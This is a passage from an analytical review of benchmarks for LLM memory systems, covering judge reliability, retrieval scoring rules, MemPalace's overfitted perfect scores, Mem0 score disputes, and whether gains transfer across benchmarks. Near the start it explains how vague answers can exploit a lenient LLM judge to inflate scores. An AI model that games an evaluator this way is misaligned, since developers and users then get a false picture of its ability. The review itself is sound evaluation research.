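The auditors also tested LoCoMo's usual judge, GPT-4o-mini, with the prompts that published evaluations use. They gave it deliberately wrong answers to all 1,540 questions. The judge caught about 89% of answers with a specific error, such as the wrong name or date, but accepted 62.81% of answers that stayed on the right topic but missed every detail. For example, if the reference answer said that a speaker had adopted a greyhound called Biscuit in May, the judge might well accept "she has a pet she is very fond of".

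The judge's instructions probably explain part of this. The prompt that Chhikara and colleagues published tells the judge to grade generously and accept an answer that touches on the same topic as the reference.

A developer could gain a lot from this leniency. Suppose a system answers 70% of the questions correctly, and for the other 30% it finds the right conversation but not the detail. If it guesses the detail wrong each time, the judge passes about 11% of those guesses and the score is 73%. If it answers in general terms instead, the judge passes about 63% of those answers and the score is 89%. Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the system to be general when unsure, would then raise the score by about 16 points without changing what the system stores or finds. This assumes that real systems' vague answers pass as often as the auditors' did, which nobody has measured.

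Other checks make LLM judges look much more reliable. *EverMemOS* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) averaged the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini and two other judges, and reports a Cohen's kappa above 0.89 against human annotators. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. *EvalMem* (2026), a framework for finding which step of a memory system failed, used GPT-5-mini as its judge. The judge agreed with human annotators on 116 of 120 answers drawn at random from three benchmarks, or 96.7%. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-4o moved no system's LoCoMo score by more than 0.6 points and changed no ranking.

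In the largest of these checks, by Yu and colleagues, three annotators reviewed all 3,768 verdicts that the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave on LoCoMo answers from 12 methods. The judge made 294 errors, and 293 of them were rejections of correct answers. It accepted only one of the roughly 1,300 answers that were wrong by the corrected scores. Its errors on LongMemEval were fewer and more balanced. Out of 1,300 verdicts, it rejected 18 correct answers and accepted 16 wrong ones.

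Differences in the judges and the answers may explain the gap between one wrong answer accepted in 1,300 and 63%. The judges were different models, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much newer than GPT-4o-mini. Yu and colleagues told the answering model to say what was missing when its memory was insufficient, which a judge can easily recognise as a failure, whereas the auditors wrote answers that are hard to judge.

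A judge can therefore be reliable on ordinary answers and still be easy to exploit. If 2% of a system's answers are vague and wrong, a judge that accepts 63% of them loses only 1.3 points of agreement with humans, which a check like *EvalMem*'s would barely detect. If tuning raised the share of such answers to 20%, the same judge would be wrong about nearly 13% of all answers, each time in the developer's favour. This resembles the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because optimisation moves the answers away from the kind that researchers used to validate the judge. The four disagreements in *EvalMem* suggest other weaknesses that tuning might exploit. They involved long answers that gave the correct value along with outdated details, replies that hedged before guessing, and dates in an unusual form.

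Tuning can also exploit a judge that is too strict. In Yu and colleagues' check, the judge rejected answers that matched the reference in meaning but not in form, such as "3" where the reference was "3 weddings". It also marked down correct answers that added a caution, such as that the speaker gave no exact date. Correcting these verdicts raised the methods' LoCoMo scores by 4 to 11 points. Mem0 rose from 45% to 56%, because 35 of its 314 answers had been wrongly rejected. A developer could gain those points by teaching the system to phrase its answers like the reference answers.

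These corrections also changed some rankings. By the judge's verdicts, a memory system called NanoMemory beat a plain search that retrieved 20 messages, 68% to 67%. After correction, it trailed 72% to 74%.

### Which stored version earns the credit

Some developers skip the judge and score only retrieval, by checking whether the system found the evidence labelled in the benchmark. But a memory system might store the June remark about fish twice, as the original message and as an extracted fact, "eats fish". The benchmark labels only the original message, so someone has to decide whether retrieving the extracted fact counts as a success.

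Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Same Ranking, Different Winner*, measured how much scores depend on which items count as correct. They saved the search results of four retrieval methods on LoCoMo and LongMemEval and scored the same results under three rules. The "Raw" rule credits only the original message, "Canonical" credits only memories derived from it, and "Source" credits either. Their measure, nDCG, gives more credit to correct items nearer the top of the list.

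Switching from the Raw rule to the Canonical rule changed the score on 83% to 94% of the questions that could be compared. On LoCoMo, it also changed which method scored best. The embedding model BGE-M3 had the highest of the four scores under Raw (0.255) but the lowest under Canonical (0.323), where another embedding model, all-MiniLM, scored highest (0.388). The sets of questions behind these figures differ slightly between methods. The choice of rule also reversed the advice on how many facts to extract from each message.

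Raw gives no credit to a system that extracted a good fact and found it, while the looser rules often give credit for memories that would not help. The researchers examined all 1,902 cases that counted as a miss under Raw but a success under both other rules. Five language models judged, by majority vote, that the credited memory fully supported the answer in only 29.2% of these cases. Panthi and Abdelfattah recommend that papers define and report their rule. Otherwise, a developer can compute all three scores and publish the highest, making the choice of rule look like an improvement in retrieval.

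### Histories that fit in the model's input

The 115,000-token histories in the common version of LongMemEval fit into the input of current models, which accept between 200,000 and a million tokens. penfieldlabs concluded that the benchmark tests how well a model handles its input rather than memory. They cite Mastra, a vendor whose system compresses conversations into written observations. GPT-4o scored 60.2% with the whole history in its input and 84.2% with Mastra's system. The auditors attributed this gain largely to the material fitting more comfortably into the input.

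The objection is weaker for older models, which can struggle to use a history even when it fits in the input, so choosing what to pass to them is a real part of remembering. GPT-4o got four in ten questions wrong even though its input contained every relevant sentence. Yu and colleagues found the same problem with Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 40 LongMemEval questions. It answered 77.5% correctly when given only the messages containing the evidence, but 42.5% when also given all the surrounding messages, about 30,000 tokens in total.

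The objection becomes more serious as models get better at reading long inputs. The full-context baseline will rise towards the scores of the memory systems, and LongMemEval scores will no longer distinguish a good memory system from none. This would happen even without tuning, so it is not an instance of Goodhart's law. The longer version of the benchmark is less vulnerable to this problem for now.

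Tuning can exploit the benchmark's small size, though. The number of entries to retrieve is one of the first settings a developer adjusts, and on a short history the best setting may be close to "everything". With older answering models, retrieving too many entries lowered accuracy. In *EvalMem*'s tests on LoCoMo, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, average accuracy peaked at eight to ten entries and was about two points lower at 20, because the extra entries were mostly distractions. A model that ignores distractions would not lose that accuracy. The setting that worked best on the benchmark would then fail a user whose history had grown to ten times the benchmark's length.

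### MemPalace's perfect scores

MemPalace shows several of these weaknesses. The actress Milla Jovovich and her collaborator Ben Sigman released this free memory system in April 2026, claiming scores of 100% on both LongMemEval and LoCoMo. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that it gathered more than 47,000 GitHub stars in two weeks. The system stores conversations word for word and files them under "wings" and "rooms", after the ancient technique of memorising things by placing them in an imagined building. The project also published an unusually frank record of how it reached its scores (MemPal, 2026), so readers can separate the overfitting from the other faults.

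The first fault is a changed metric. LongMemEval scores a system's answers, but MemPalace's test scored only retrieval. The search ranked about 48 sessions, and the test counted a success if the benchmark labelled at least one of the top five as evidence. By this measure, a plain search with a standard embedding model scored 96.6%. Dey and Viradecha put the accuracy of the system's answers at about 67%.

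The measure also makes some of the hardest questions easier to pass. A question that combines three sessions needs all three for a correct answer, but the test counted finding any one of them as a success. Five sessions drawn at random from 48 would include a labelled session 10% of the time if only one were labelled, and 29% of the time if three were. MemPalace found at least one labelled session for 98.5% of the questions that combine several sessions, its second-best result among the six question types.

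The 96.6% is a reproducible result on an easier task, and it involved no tuning, so it is not a case of overfitting. It became misleading when the project listed it beside other companies' scores for answering questions.

Overfitting came in on the way from 96.6% to 100%. The record gives each step:

| Change | Score | Questions, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 96.6% | 483 |
| Boost for matching keywords | 97.8% | 489 |
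| Boost for sessions near the relevant date | 98.4% | 492 |
| A language model reorders the results | 98.8% | 494 |
| Sixteen patterns that detect preferences | 99.4% | 497 |
| Three patches for the last three failures | 100% | 500 |

In the last step, the developers looked up the three questions that every earlier version had failed and wrote a fix for each. One question contained a phrase in quotation marks, so they moved sessions with that exact phrase up the ranking. Another mentioned someone called Rachel, so they did the same for people's names. The third was about a high-school reunion, and its evidence was a remark that began "I still remember". They added patterns that create an extra searchable note for that phrase and others such as "when I was in high school". The three labelled sessions moved to first, second and third place in their respective searches.

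MemPal calls this "teaching to the test" and concedes that the 100% doesn't show whether the fixes work on other questions. It describes the earlier steps as honest because each addressed a category of failure rather than a single question. That distinction isn't clear-cut, because according to the record, the sixteen preference patterns came from reading the failed questions, and each corresponds to a failure found there. Matching keywords and dates would probably help on any set of conversations, and matching names and quoted phrases might too. But the developers measured these changes on the questions that had prompted them, so the size of the real improvement is unknown.

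To test whether the patches generalise, MemPal split the 500 questions into 50 for tuning and 450 for a final score. The patched system scored 98.4% on the 450 (the record also gives this as 442 out of 450, which is 98.2%). MemPal takes this as evidence that the patches generalise, but it isn't. The 100% run used a language model to reorder the results, and this run did not. A fairer comparison is with the version that had only the keyword and date boosts, which also ran without a language model and scored 98.4% on all 500 questions. There is no sign that the later rules helped or hurt on other questions.

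The developers had also seen failures from the 450 questions, because they read failures from the full set throughout and made the split only after writing the patches. A split protects a final score only if the developer makes it before tuning. If this split was random, the chance that all three patched questions landed among the 50 rather than the 450 is about one in a thousand.

The perfect score on LoCoMo has a different cause. The system was set to retrieve 50 sessions for each question, but LoCoMo's conversations have only 19 to 32, so every search returned the whole conversation. Claude Sonnet then picked out the relevant session by reading. MemPal acknowledges that this bypasses the search. The problem is the test setting, not overfitting, since 50 could be chosen without looking at any questions. New LoCoMo questions wouldn't have exposed it, because the search would have returned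 every session for those too. The 93.6% ceiling from the audit doesn't apply here, because it concerns reference answers and this test didn't check answers.

With ten sessions retrieved per question, still more than a third of an average conversation, plain search found the evidence for 60.3% of LoCoMo's questions, and a version with keyword rules found it for 88.9%. To reach the higher figure, the developers had to remove people's names from the keyword matching, because both speakers' names appear in every LoCoMo session and so don't help tell sessions apart. On LongMemEval, a boost for names had fixed the failure on the question about Rachel, so the value of a rule about names evidently depends on who is talking in the benchmark.

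The project corrected itself quickly once outsiders complained. MemPalace's *History, Corrections, and Public Notices* (2026) records two rounds of corrections. On 7 April the founders withdrew a claim of lossless compression, since the compressed mode scored 84.2% on the retrieval test against 96.6% for the full text. They also conceded that the 34% improvement they had advertised for the palace structure came from filtering by category, a standard feature of the underlying database. On 14 April the project removed both perfect scores from its public comparisons, along with the tables that mixed retrieval scores with answer scores. The 34% claim had stayed on several pages for a week after its retraction. The project's front page now leads with 96.6%, labels it as retrieval, and omits competitors because, MemPalace says, they publish different metrics.

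Dey and Viradecha discuss the error of confusing retrieval scores with answer accuracy, but their own comparison still lists Mastra's 94.9% as a retrieval score. According to MemPal, that figure is the accuracy of Mastra's answers.

In *Inside the MemPalace*, a data scientist at the advertising group WPP tested MemPalace on questions from HotPotQA, a public dataset that pairs each question with the passages containing the answer. With default settings, MemPalace's top five results contained the right sentences 83.8% of the time, compared with 84.8% for plain vector search with the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2. WPP's conclusion that the published score of 96.6% "did not hold up" goes too far. That score was for finding the right session in a chat history, and a lower score for finding the right sentences in a set of documents doesn't mean that the 96.6% was inflated.

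The comparison with plain search is more informative because both systems were tested on the same documents. It suggests that the palace structure added nothing. The project's own results support this, since a version that used rooms to adjust the ranking scored 89.4% on LongMemEval, seven points below plain search.

### Mem0's many scores on LoCoMo

MemPalace's scores came from one team that kept a record. It is harder to trace the differences when several teams test the same product. Published LoCoMo scores for Mem0 range from 29.3%, in the paper *User as Code*, to the company's own 92.5%. The paper on Hindsight Memory-PRM, a method for training memory systems, gives two more, 69.7% and 74.7%. The following scores show some of what varies:

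| Score | Source | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Yu and colleagues | Open-source version; Qwen3-32B builds the memories and answers; 314 questions from two conversations |
| 61.0% | Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini answers; average of three judges; 1,540 questions |
| 64.2% | Hu and colleagues | The same, but GPT-4.1-mini answers |
| 66.9% | Chhikara and colleagues | Mem0's own test of its 2025 version |
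| 85.0% | Dey and Viradecha | Mem0's new algorithm of April 2026 |
| 92.5% | Mem0 | The company's current figure |

A few of the differences have been measured. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a better answering model added about three points. In Yu and colleagues' test, the judge wrongly rejected some of Mem0's answers, which lowered its score by 11 points. That result is less certain because the test used only two conversations.

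Another possible cause is that the dates of messages reached the system in one set-up but got lost in the other, though neither paper reports such a problem. This could explain why the scores differed most on temporal questions, of which Mem0 answered 15% correctly in Yu and colleagues' test and between 55% and 58% in Hu and colleagues'. The gap on the other question types was much smaller, and Mem0 did better on open-domain questions in Yu and colleagues' test.

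Changes to the product probably account for much of the rise from 66.9% to 92.5%, but the company measured both scores itself. A vendor knows how to configure its own system and has good reason to keep tuning it until the score is good, while a competitor who needs a baseline usually runs the default settings once. Yu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues were each presenting their own memory system, which scored higher in both cases. As penfieldlabs pointed out, LoCoMo has no standard procedure for loading the conversations or prompting the answering model, so vendors and competitors can both defend their choices.

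A dispute in 2025 showed how much such choices can change a score. In April, Mem0's paper reported 66.9% for its own product and 66.0% for its competitor Zep. Zep objected that Mem0 had set up Zep's product incorrectly, with mistakes in assigning speaker roles and recording message times, and reported its own score as 84%. Zep also pointed out that in Mem0's paper, giving the model the whole conversation had scored about 73%, higher than either product's score there.

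Mem0 replied that Zep had counted correct answers to LoCoMo's 446 adversarial questions but divided the total by only the other 1,540 questions. Such an error alone could raise a score by as much as 29 percentage points. Mem0 put Zep's corrected score at 58.4%, and Zep later revised its own figure to 75.1%.

None of these changes involved tuning on the questions or had anything to do with how well either product remembers, but they were large enough to decide which company could claim the lead. When Hu and colleagues later tested both products with the same answering model and judges, Zep scored 81.1% and Mem0 61.0%. Mem0's paper had put them less than one point apart, but here the gap was 20 points.

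## Do gains on one memory benchmark carry over to another?

Suppose a developer trains a memory system on LoCoMo until it scores 80%, then runs it on LongMemEval and gets 60%. The drop may only mean that LongMemEval is harder. To find out whether the gain transferred to LongMemEval, the developer needs more scores. The untrained system's score on LongMemEval shows whether the LoCoMo training helped there at all. The same system's score when trained on LongMemEval itself shows how much training could have helped. Running an untuned baseline, such as full context, on both tests shows how much they differ in difficulty.

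With those scores, the developer can work out how much of the available gain carried over:

share transferred = (transferred score − untrained score) / (natively trained score − untrained score)

All three scores come from the second test, LongMemEval. If the untrained system gets 50% and one trained on LongMemEval itself gets 75%, then the 60% above means that 40% of the gain transferred. A negative share means that training on LoCoMo made the system worse on LongMemEval.

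### From LoCoMo to LongMemEval

Few studies report enough to calculate this share. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Hindsight Memory-PRM*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, to manage an assistant's memory. As each message arrives, the model can write a new entry, merge the information into an existing entry or do nothing. It never deletes anything, and the store also keeps every message word for word.

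Memory decisions are hard to reward because a fact stored in March may not matter until September. The team therefore generated test questions about each session, keeping only those that could be answered from one message but not from the rest of the conversation. A separate model answers these questions from the memory store and names the entries it relied on. The method then deletes the relevant entry and asks again. An entry gets a credit of 0.3 if the search retrieved it for a correct answer, 0.6 if the answer relied on it, and 1 if the answer becomes wrong without it. It gets −1 if deleting it turns a wrong answer into a right one. The training reward combines these credits with the overall test score, a penalty for missed facts, and a smaller model's predictions of how useful each decision will be.

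The team trained on four of LoCoMo's conversations, used a fifth to choose settings and kept the other five for the final score. On those five, the trained system scored 77.5%, compared with 58.6% for the same system with an untrained model. The 975 test questions include the adversarial ones that most developers leave out. When GLM-5-Chat replaced both the answering model and the judge, the trained system scored 74.8%, and its lead over a version that had only learned to imitate a larger model fell from 15.0 points to 14.4. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from tuning to one particular judge.

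The system trained on LoCoMo scored 58.4% on 400 test questions from LongMemEval. The untrained model scored 61.0%, so the LoCoMo training seems to have done slight harm. Jia and colleagues also trained a model on LongMemEval by the same method, and it scored 79.0% on the same questions.

That comparison is probably unfair, because the systems did not all use the same storage schema. The schema is the set of written rules for what the memory manager should store and how it should organise it. The one for LoCoMo provides for dated events and for stable facts about each speaker. For LongMemEval, the team rewrote it in five ways:

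- It records what the assistant said as well as what the user said.
- When a fact changes, it keeps the current value, the date of the change and the previous value.
- It covers objects, places and ideas as well as people.
- It has a format for procedures such as recipes and schedules.
- It groups repeated events in one entry that lists every instance, so that the assistant can count them.

Under the new rules, the remark about fish from the packing-list conversation would become something like "eats fish since June, previously vegetarian". The team then rebuilt the store with the new schema, without retraining the model:

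| Where the model trained | Score with LoCoMo schema | Score with LongMemEval schema |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Not reported | 61.0% (probably) |
| LoCoMo | 58.4% | 71.2% |
| LongMemEval | 63.5% | 79.0% |

The paper doesn't state which schema the untrained model used, but it was probably the adapted one, because the paper lists that model's 61.0% beside the 79.0% and labels it "same scaffold". If so, the fair comparison is between 71.2% and 61.0%. Training on LoCoMo then raised the LongMemEval score by about 10 points, compared with 18 from native training, so 57% of the gain transferred.

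Jia and colleagues give a more favourable figure of 90%, which is 71.2 divided by 79.0. By that measure, the untrained model already reaches 77% of native accuracy.

The untrained model scored about the same on both benchmarks, and so did the natively trained models, so difficulty does not seem to explain the missing 43%. The schema mattered more than which benchmark the model had trained on. Using the LoCoMo schema on LongMemEval lowered scores by 13 to 16 points, while training on LoCoMo instead of LongMemEval lowered them by 5 to 8.

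The 71.2% reflects some tailoring to LongMemEval as well as transfer, because the team designed the new schema after counting the question types in 100 LongMemEval training questions. Of these, 11 concerned the assistant's own statements and 16 concerned changed facts. The team did not look at the test questions, but a developer building for real users has no such list to work from. Some of the new rules would probably help those users anyway, since people do change their diets and ask assistants to repeat recipes.

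### A training stage that helped on only one test

Having a large model turn every conversation into memories is expensive. In *PSD*, Suhail, Xia and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) gave this job to much smaller models. They worked with Memora, a memory system that normally uses GPT-4.1-mini and is unrelated to Uddin and colleagues' benchmark of the same name.

The small models first learned to imitate GPT-4.1-mini's output on half of LoCoMo. In the last stage, pseudo self-distillation (PSD), two copies of the same small model worked on the same task. One copy, the teacher, had GPT-4.1-mini's answer in its prompt. The other, the student, learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word without having that answer. The team tested the models after each stage on LoCoMo and on 100 questions from LongMemEval, which was not used in training.

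| Model size (parameters) | Benchmark | Untrained | After imitation | After PSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | LoCoMo | 16.9% | 76.7% | 82.1% |
| 0.6 billion | LongMemEval | 25% | 55% | 53% |
| 1.7 billion | LoCoMo | 66.8% | 78.0% | 82.1% |
| 1.7 billion | LongMemEval | 47% | 73% | 68% |
| 4 billion | LoCoMo | 74.6% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| 4 billion | LongMemEval | 60% | 78% | 77% |

Imitation raised scores in every case. PSD raised them by 4 to 9 points on LoCoMo but lowered them by 1 to 5 on LongMemEval. Suhail and colleagues suggest that PSD may have adapted the models to the structure of LoCoMo's conversations, which would make the gain specific to that benchmark.

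There are too few test questions to settle whether gains carry over. A loss of one point is one question out of 100. The LoCoMo results are also less reliable than they look, because the percentages for most of the trained models are consistent with a total of only 123 questions, whereas those for the untrained models are consistent with all 1,540. If so, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's gain from PSD on LoCoMo would be five questions.

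The sample of LongMemEval questions may also understate the loss. The team drew about equal numbers of each type, although questions about time and questions that combine several sessions make up more than half of the full benchmark. The largest model did worse on both of these types after PSD. Weighting its results by the full benchmark's proportions increases the loss from one point to almost eight. This is a rough estimate, since the sample has only 16 or 17 questions of each type.

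The large gain from imitation is easier to explain. Untrained small models often produced records that Memora can't use because they had missing fields or broke off halfway. Learning to fill in the records properly should help on any benchmark. The PSD stage started from models that could already do this, so they had fewer generally useful skills left to learn. Without a model trained on LongMemEval, we can't calculate what share of either gain transferred.

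### When the second test is harder

LoCoMo and LongMemEval mostly test recall of facts from earlier conversations. LoCoMo-Plus, by Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), tests whether a system applies such facts without being asked for them. In one example, a user mentions preparing for an important exam and wanting to avoid distractions. Much later, the user asks whether to start a new TV series. A good answer takes the exam into account, even though the question contains no hint of it.

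Li and colleagues built the test by having language models write short dialogues that reveal a goal, a value or a state of mind, and then later questions that depend on those dialogues. They removed pairs with similar wording, had people check the rest, and inserted them into LoCoMo's conversations. An LLM judge decides whether the answer respects the earlier remark. The judge agreed with two human annotators somewhat less often (0.80 and 0.82) than the annotators agreed with each other (0.90).

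In *JustMem*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran several systems on both LoCoMo and the 401 new questions:

| System | LoCoMo | LoCoMo-Plus | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the input | 57.2% | 21.7% | 35.5 |
| Plain search (RAG) | 63.8% | 15.7% | 48.1 |
| A-Mem | 67.9% | 18.2% | 49.7 |
| MemOS | 65.1% | 31.7% | 33.5 |
| JustMem | 79.6% | 62.6% | 17.0 |

A-Mem's drop of 50 points looks like a textbook case of overfitting to LoCoMo. But the model with the whole conversation in its input lost 35.5 points, and it has no memory system that anyone could have tuned. LoCoMo-Plus is simply much harder. MemOS lost slightly less than this baseline. (Its LoCoMo score is identical to the one that the paper's main table gives for MemoryOS, a different system, so one of the labels may be wrong.)

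A-Mem lost 14 points more than the baseline. Plain search lost nearly as many extra points, and nobody tuned it to LoCoMo either. Both systems search for text that resembles the question, and LoCoMo-Plus excludes, by design, the questions for which this works. A-Mem's way of searching is enough to explain its extra loss.

The benchmark team's own results support the same conclusion. With GPT-4o as the model, scores fell between LoCoMo and LoCoMo-Plus by 41.9 points for the full-context baseline, 42.4 for A-Mem and 41.4 for Mem0. The team's three plain-search baselines fell by only 23 to 30 points, but they had scored just 37% to 45% on LoCoMo, so their scores had less room to fall. The size of a drop is therefore a poor measure of overfitting, even when it is compared with a baseline's drop.

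JustMem's small drop is impressive, but it doesn't rule out test-specific gains. Chen and colleagues built JustMem themselves. When a question seems to need evidence from several places, the system rewrites it in up to two other ways and searches with each version, which is a good way to find a remark that shares no words with the question. The small drop may therefore come from a better search method, regardless of how much the system was tuned on LoCoMo.

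### Evidence that gains do transfer

Some teams have reported transfer from very little training data. *Memory-R2* (2026) describes a memory manager trained on only two LoCoMo conversations. Without further training, it outperformed its untrained base model on LongMemEval, MSC-Self-Instruct and MemBench by every measure the team reported. This suggests that it learned more than the quirks of two conversations between simulated friends.

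The gain also didn't depend on one answering model. Training the memory manager raised LoCoMo scores for word overlap with the reference answers from 26.4 to 45.2 when a small model wrote the answers, and from 30.6 to 49.7 when the much larger GPT-OSS-120B wrote them. Both gains were about 19 points, so the stored memories themselves had probably become more useful, at least for LoCoMo's questions.

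This is only limited evidence, because the untrained model is the easiest baseline to beat. As Suhail and colleagues' small models show, a model can improve a lot on a new benchmark just by learning to produce usable records. Comparing these results with those of a version of *Memory-R2* trained on LongMemEval would show how much of the possible gain was missing.

Its predecessor, *Memory-R1* (2025), used even less training data. The team trained the system on 152 LoCoMo questions, used 81 to choose settings and kept 1,307 for testing. They then tested it on LongMemEval and another set of conversations without further training. *Uni-Mem* (2026) similarly used two parts of LoCoMo for training, one for validation and seven for testing, with LongMemEval as the unseen benchmark.

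Keeping a second benchmark out of training is good practice, but LongMemEval is a fair test of transfer only if developers don't also use it to choose which version to publish. Otherwise, they can pick a version that scored well partly by luck, which inflates the transfer score too. Developers have an obvious reason to check LongMemEval early because it is now the usual second test for systems trained on LoCoMo.

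In their main comparison, Chen and colleagues ran five memory systems on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, all with GPT-4.1-mini. On both benchmarks, JustMem came first, followed by LightMem, SimpleMem, A-Mem and MemoryOS. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would match only once in 120 times. Recht and colleagues similarly found that the ranking of image classifiers barely changed on new images. The matching order suggests that the large differences between memory systems on LoCoMo are not just quirks of that test, although JustMem beat LightMem there by only half a point.

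The advantage of using a memory system over full context carried over less well. On LoCoMo, all five systems beat the full-context baseline, which scored 57.2%. On LongMemEval, the baseline scored 77.2%, and only JustMem beat it. The LoCoMo result is doubtful because the baseline's score is unusually low. Suhail and colleagues quote 82.5% for full context on LoCoMo, higher than any of the five systems scored in Chen and colleagues' test.

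### Memory systems against plain search

A developer can also check whether a memory system beats plain search on benchmarks other than the one its paper featured. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian et al., 2026) compares 11 systems with a RAG baseline that searches the original conversations, across three benchmarks and three language models. In 90 of the 99 results, the memory system scored lower than RAG with two rounds of search. The second round gives RAG an advantage, but RAG with one round still beat the memory system in 75 results.

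Memory-R2 learned to manage memory on LoCoMo, which was not one of the three benchmarks. Mem-T seems to have done the same, since *All-in-One Memory* (2026) describes copying Mem-T's division of LoCoMo into training, validation and test sets. The two systems scored below two-round RAG in 15 of their 18 results. On LongMemEval, with the smallest language model, Memory-R2 got 65.8% and RAG got 72.2%. This doesn't contradict the transfer that the Memory-R2 team reported, because training can improve a memory manager and still leave it worse than not using one.

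He and colleagues call the questions that plain search gets right but a memory system gets wrong the system's "memory tax", and the reverse its "memory benefit". To find out where the losses come from, they traced individual facts from the conversations into the memory stores. Memory-R2 had kept 73% of the facts intact, lost part of the content of 15%, lost most of the content of 6%, and had no entry for 7%. Facts that survive can also become harder to find, because the system has spread them over several entries, mixed them with other material or reworded them.

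None of this is specific to tuning, since a system that summarises conversations would lose details even if nobody had optimised it for a benchmark. He et al. also point out that many current tests favour plain search. On some of them, a method that only matches rare keywords scores above 50%. A memory system has little chance to show a benefit on questions that a keyword search can answer.

Plain search's score depends heavily on who sets it up. On LongMemEval, it scored between 70% and 90% in He and colleagues' tests, 68% in Chen and colleagues' and between 38% and 52% in Jia and colleagues'. The tests used different language models, question samples and amounts of retrieved text. The teams' aims also differed, since He and colleagues needed a strong baseline for their argument, while the other two teams were presenting their own memory systems. The 90 out of 99 result therefore comes from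 comparing a carefully built search with memory systems, most of them run near their official settings. He and colleagues did increase the amount that most of these systems retrieved, and they acknowledge that tuning each system further might improve its results.

Memory systems did improve results when the alternative was no memory at all. Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested models on 40 six-step shopping tasks from MemoryArena, a benchmark in which later steps depend on earlier ones. The models could learn about previous steps only through a memory system. Without one, they completed 23.8% of the steps on average, compared with 31.6% with Mem0 and 31.1% with Hindsight, a system unrelated to Jia and colleagues' method.

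The gain depended heavily on the language model. Mem0 added 16.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 for Claude Opus 4.8, but nothing for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A developer who had tested Mem0 only with GPT-5.5 would have expected far too much from it with the other two models. Retrieving more entries did not guarantee success either. A third system, Acontext, retrieved the most, but by the team's automatic measure the models used only 15% of what it retrieved, compared with 84% for Mem0.

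Even with three attempts, models completed all six steps in at most 2.5% of the tasks. These tasks are hard for reasons besides memory, so the low rate alone does not show that memory failed. If a model completes 32% of steps and its successes are independent, it will complete six in a row about once in a thousand attempts. Waseem and colleagues did not tune any system on one benchmark and test it on another, so their results show that memory can help on a new kind of task, but not whether gains from tuning carry over.

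### Conditions that help or prevent transfer

The condition with the most support for gains carrying over is a schema that suits both tests. The LoCoMo schema hurt Jia and colleagues' system on LongMemEval even when the model had trained on LongMemEval, so better training would not have removed the problem. Keeping the original conversations as a fallback can reduce such losses. SimpleMem's LongMemEval score rose from 73.6% to 82.8%, slightly above plain search, when He and colleagues let it search the original text alongside its own memories. But a fallback isn't always enough, since Jia and colleagues' system did worse with the LoCoMo schema even though its store contained every message word for word.

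The reward used in training may matter as much. Jia and colleagues trained another version of their model on LoCoMo using only the overall test score as the reward, with no credit for individual entries. This version scored 4.8 points higher than the untrained model on LoCoMo. On LongMemEval, it scored 44.1% with the LoCoMo schema and 52.6% with the adapted one. If the untrained model's 61.0% also used the adapted schema, training lowered the LongMemEval score by about eight points. This is the clearest sign in these studies that optimising for one memory benchmark can make a system worse on another.

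The same reward added five points when the team trained and tested on LongMemEval. One possible reason for the harm described above is that a single score for dozens of decisions doesn't identify which ones helped, so the model may pick up habits that happened to coincide with good scores on the four training conversations. Jia and colleagues say Memory-R1 and Mem-α, another trained memory manager, also rely on this kind of reward. Those systems are worth checking for the same problem, but one result on one pair of benchmarks isn't enough to assume they have it.

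Gains should also carry over better when two benchmarks share question types, though the evidence is mixed. LoCoMo has no facts that change, and Suhail and colleagues' largest model scored 14 out of 17 on LongMemEval's questions about changed facts both before and after all its LoCoMo training. But LoCoMo's conversations also have no assistant, and the same model improved from 9 to 16 out of 17 on questions about what the assistant had said. Perhaps a model can easily store an assistant's recommendation once it can write proper records, while for a changed fact it also needs a rule for what to do with the old value.

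Training on more conversations might also help, because a habit that suits two conversations is less likely to suit ten. Comparing results across studies doesn't show this. Memory-R2 improved on LongMemEval after training on two conversations, while the simple-reward version of Jia and colleagues' model apparently got worse after training on four. This is weak evidence, because the systems differ in many other ways. A better experiment would train the same system on one, two, four and eight LoCoMo conversations, with the schema and reward unchanged, and test each version on LongMemEval.

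## Does a higher score make an assistant's memory better for its users?

Even if a gain on LoCoMo carries over to LongMemEval, the assistant has mostly become better at answering direct questions about old conversations. Users seldom ask such questions. They ask for a recipe, for example, and expect the assistant to take into account what they eat. Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026), in *MemUse*, tested whether better answers to direct questions make users more satisfied, and found that accuracy could more than triple with no visible effect on satisfaction.

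### Four months with an AI diary

Between November 2025 and February 2026, forty people kept a diary by chatting with "Luke", an AI companion that ran on GPT-4.1-mini. They wrote about whatever they liked, for at least an hour and about 2,000 words a month, and rated each session from 1 to 7. The study collected 1,872 sessions.

The software randomly assigned each session one of seven memory conditions. In the simplest, the model received only a summary of earlier conversations, averaging about 127 words. Three conditions also included earlier messages, either the most important 10%, the most important 50%, or all of them. The other three added only the ten closest matches from a search of those same sets of messages.

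Sumida and colleagues ran the same seven set-ups on LoCoMo and two similar benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with the full history, but satisfaction barely changed. Every set-up's mean satisfaction rating was within 0.06 standard deviations of the summary-only mean, and the full-history mean was slightly below it.

This comparison uses 1,270 sessions from 29 users. The team left out nine people who gave nearly the same rating every time and two whose entries looked pasted or templated, but including them gave the same result. The study had enough data to rule out a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. It would have detected a difference of 0.1 standard deviations only about one time in five, so the extra memory may still have brought a small benefit. Slower replies don't seem to have hidden a larger benefit. Each reply took 3.3 seconds with the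 full history and 1.9 with the summary alone, but response times had no clear relation to ratings.

### Recalling a fact and using it

The team's explanation is that in a benchmark the assistant is asked for a fact, while in conversation it has to notice that a fact matters and work it into the reply. To test this, they searched the diary sessions for moments when a user referred to an earlier conversation ("as I mentioned before") or asked whether Luke remembered something. They found 72 such moments and wrote 316 questions about the facts the users were referring to.

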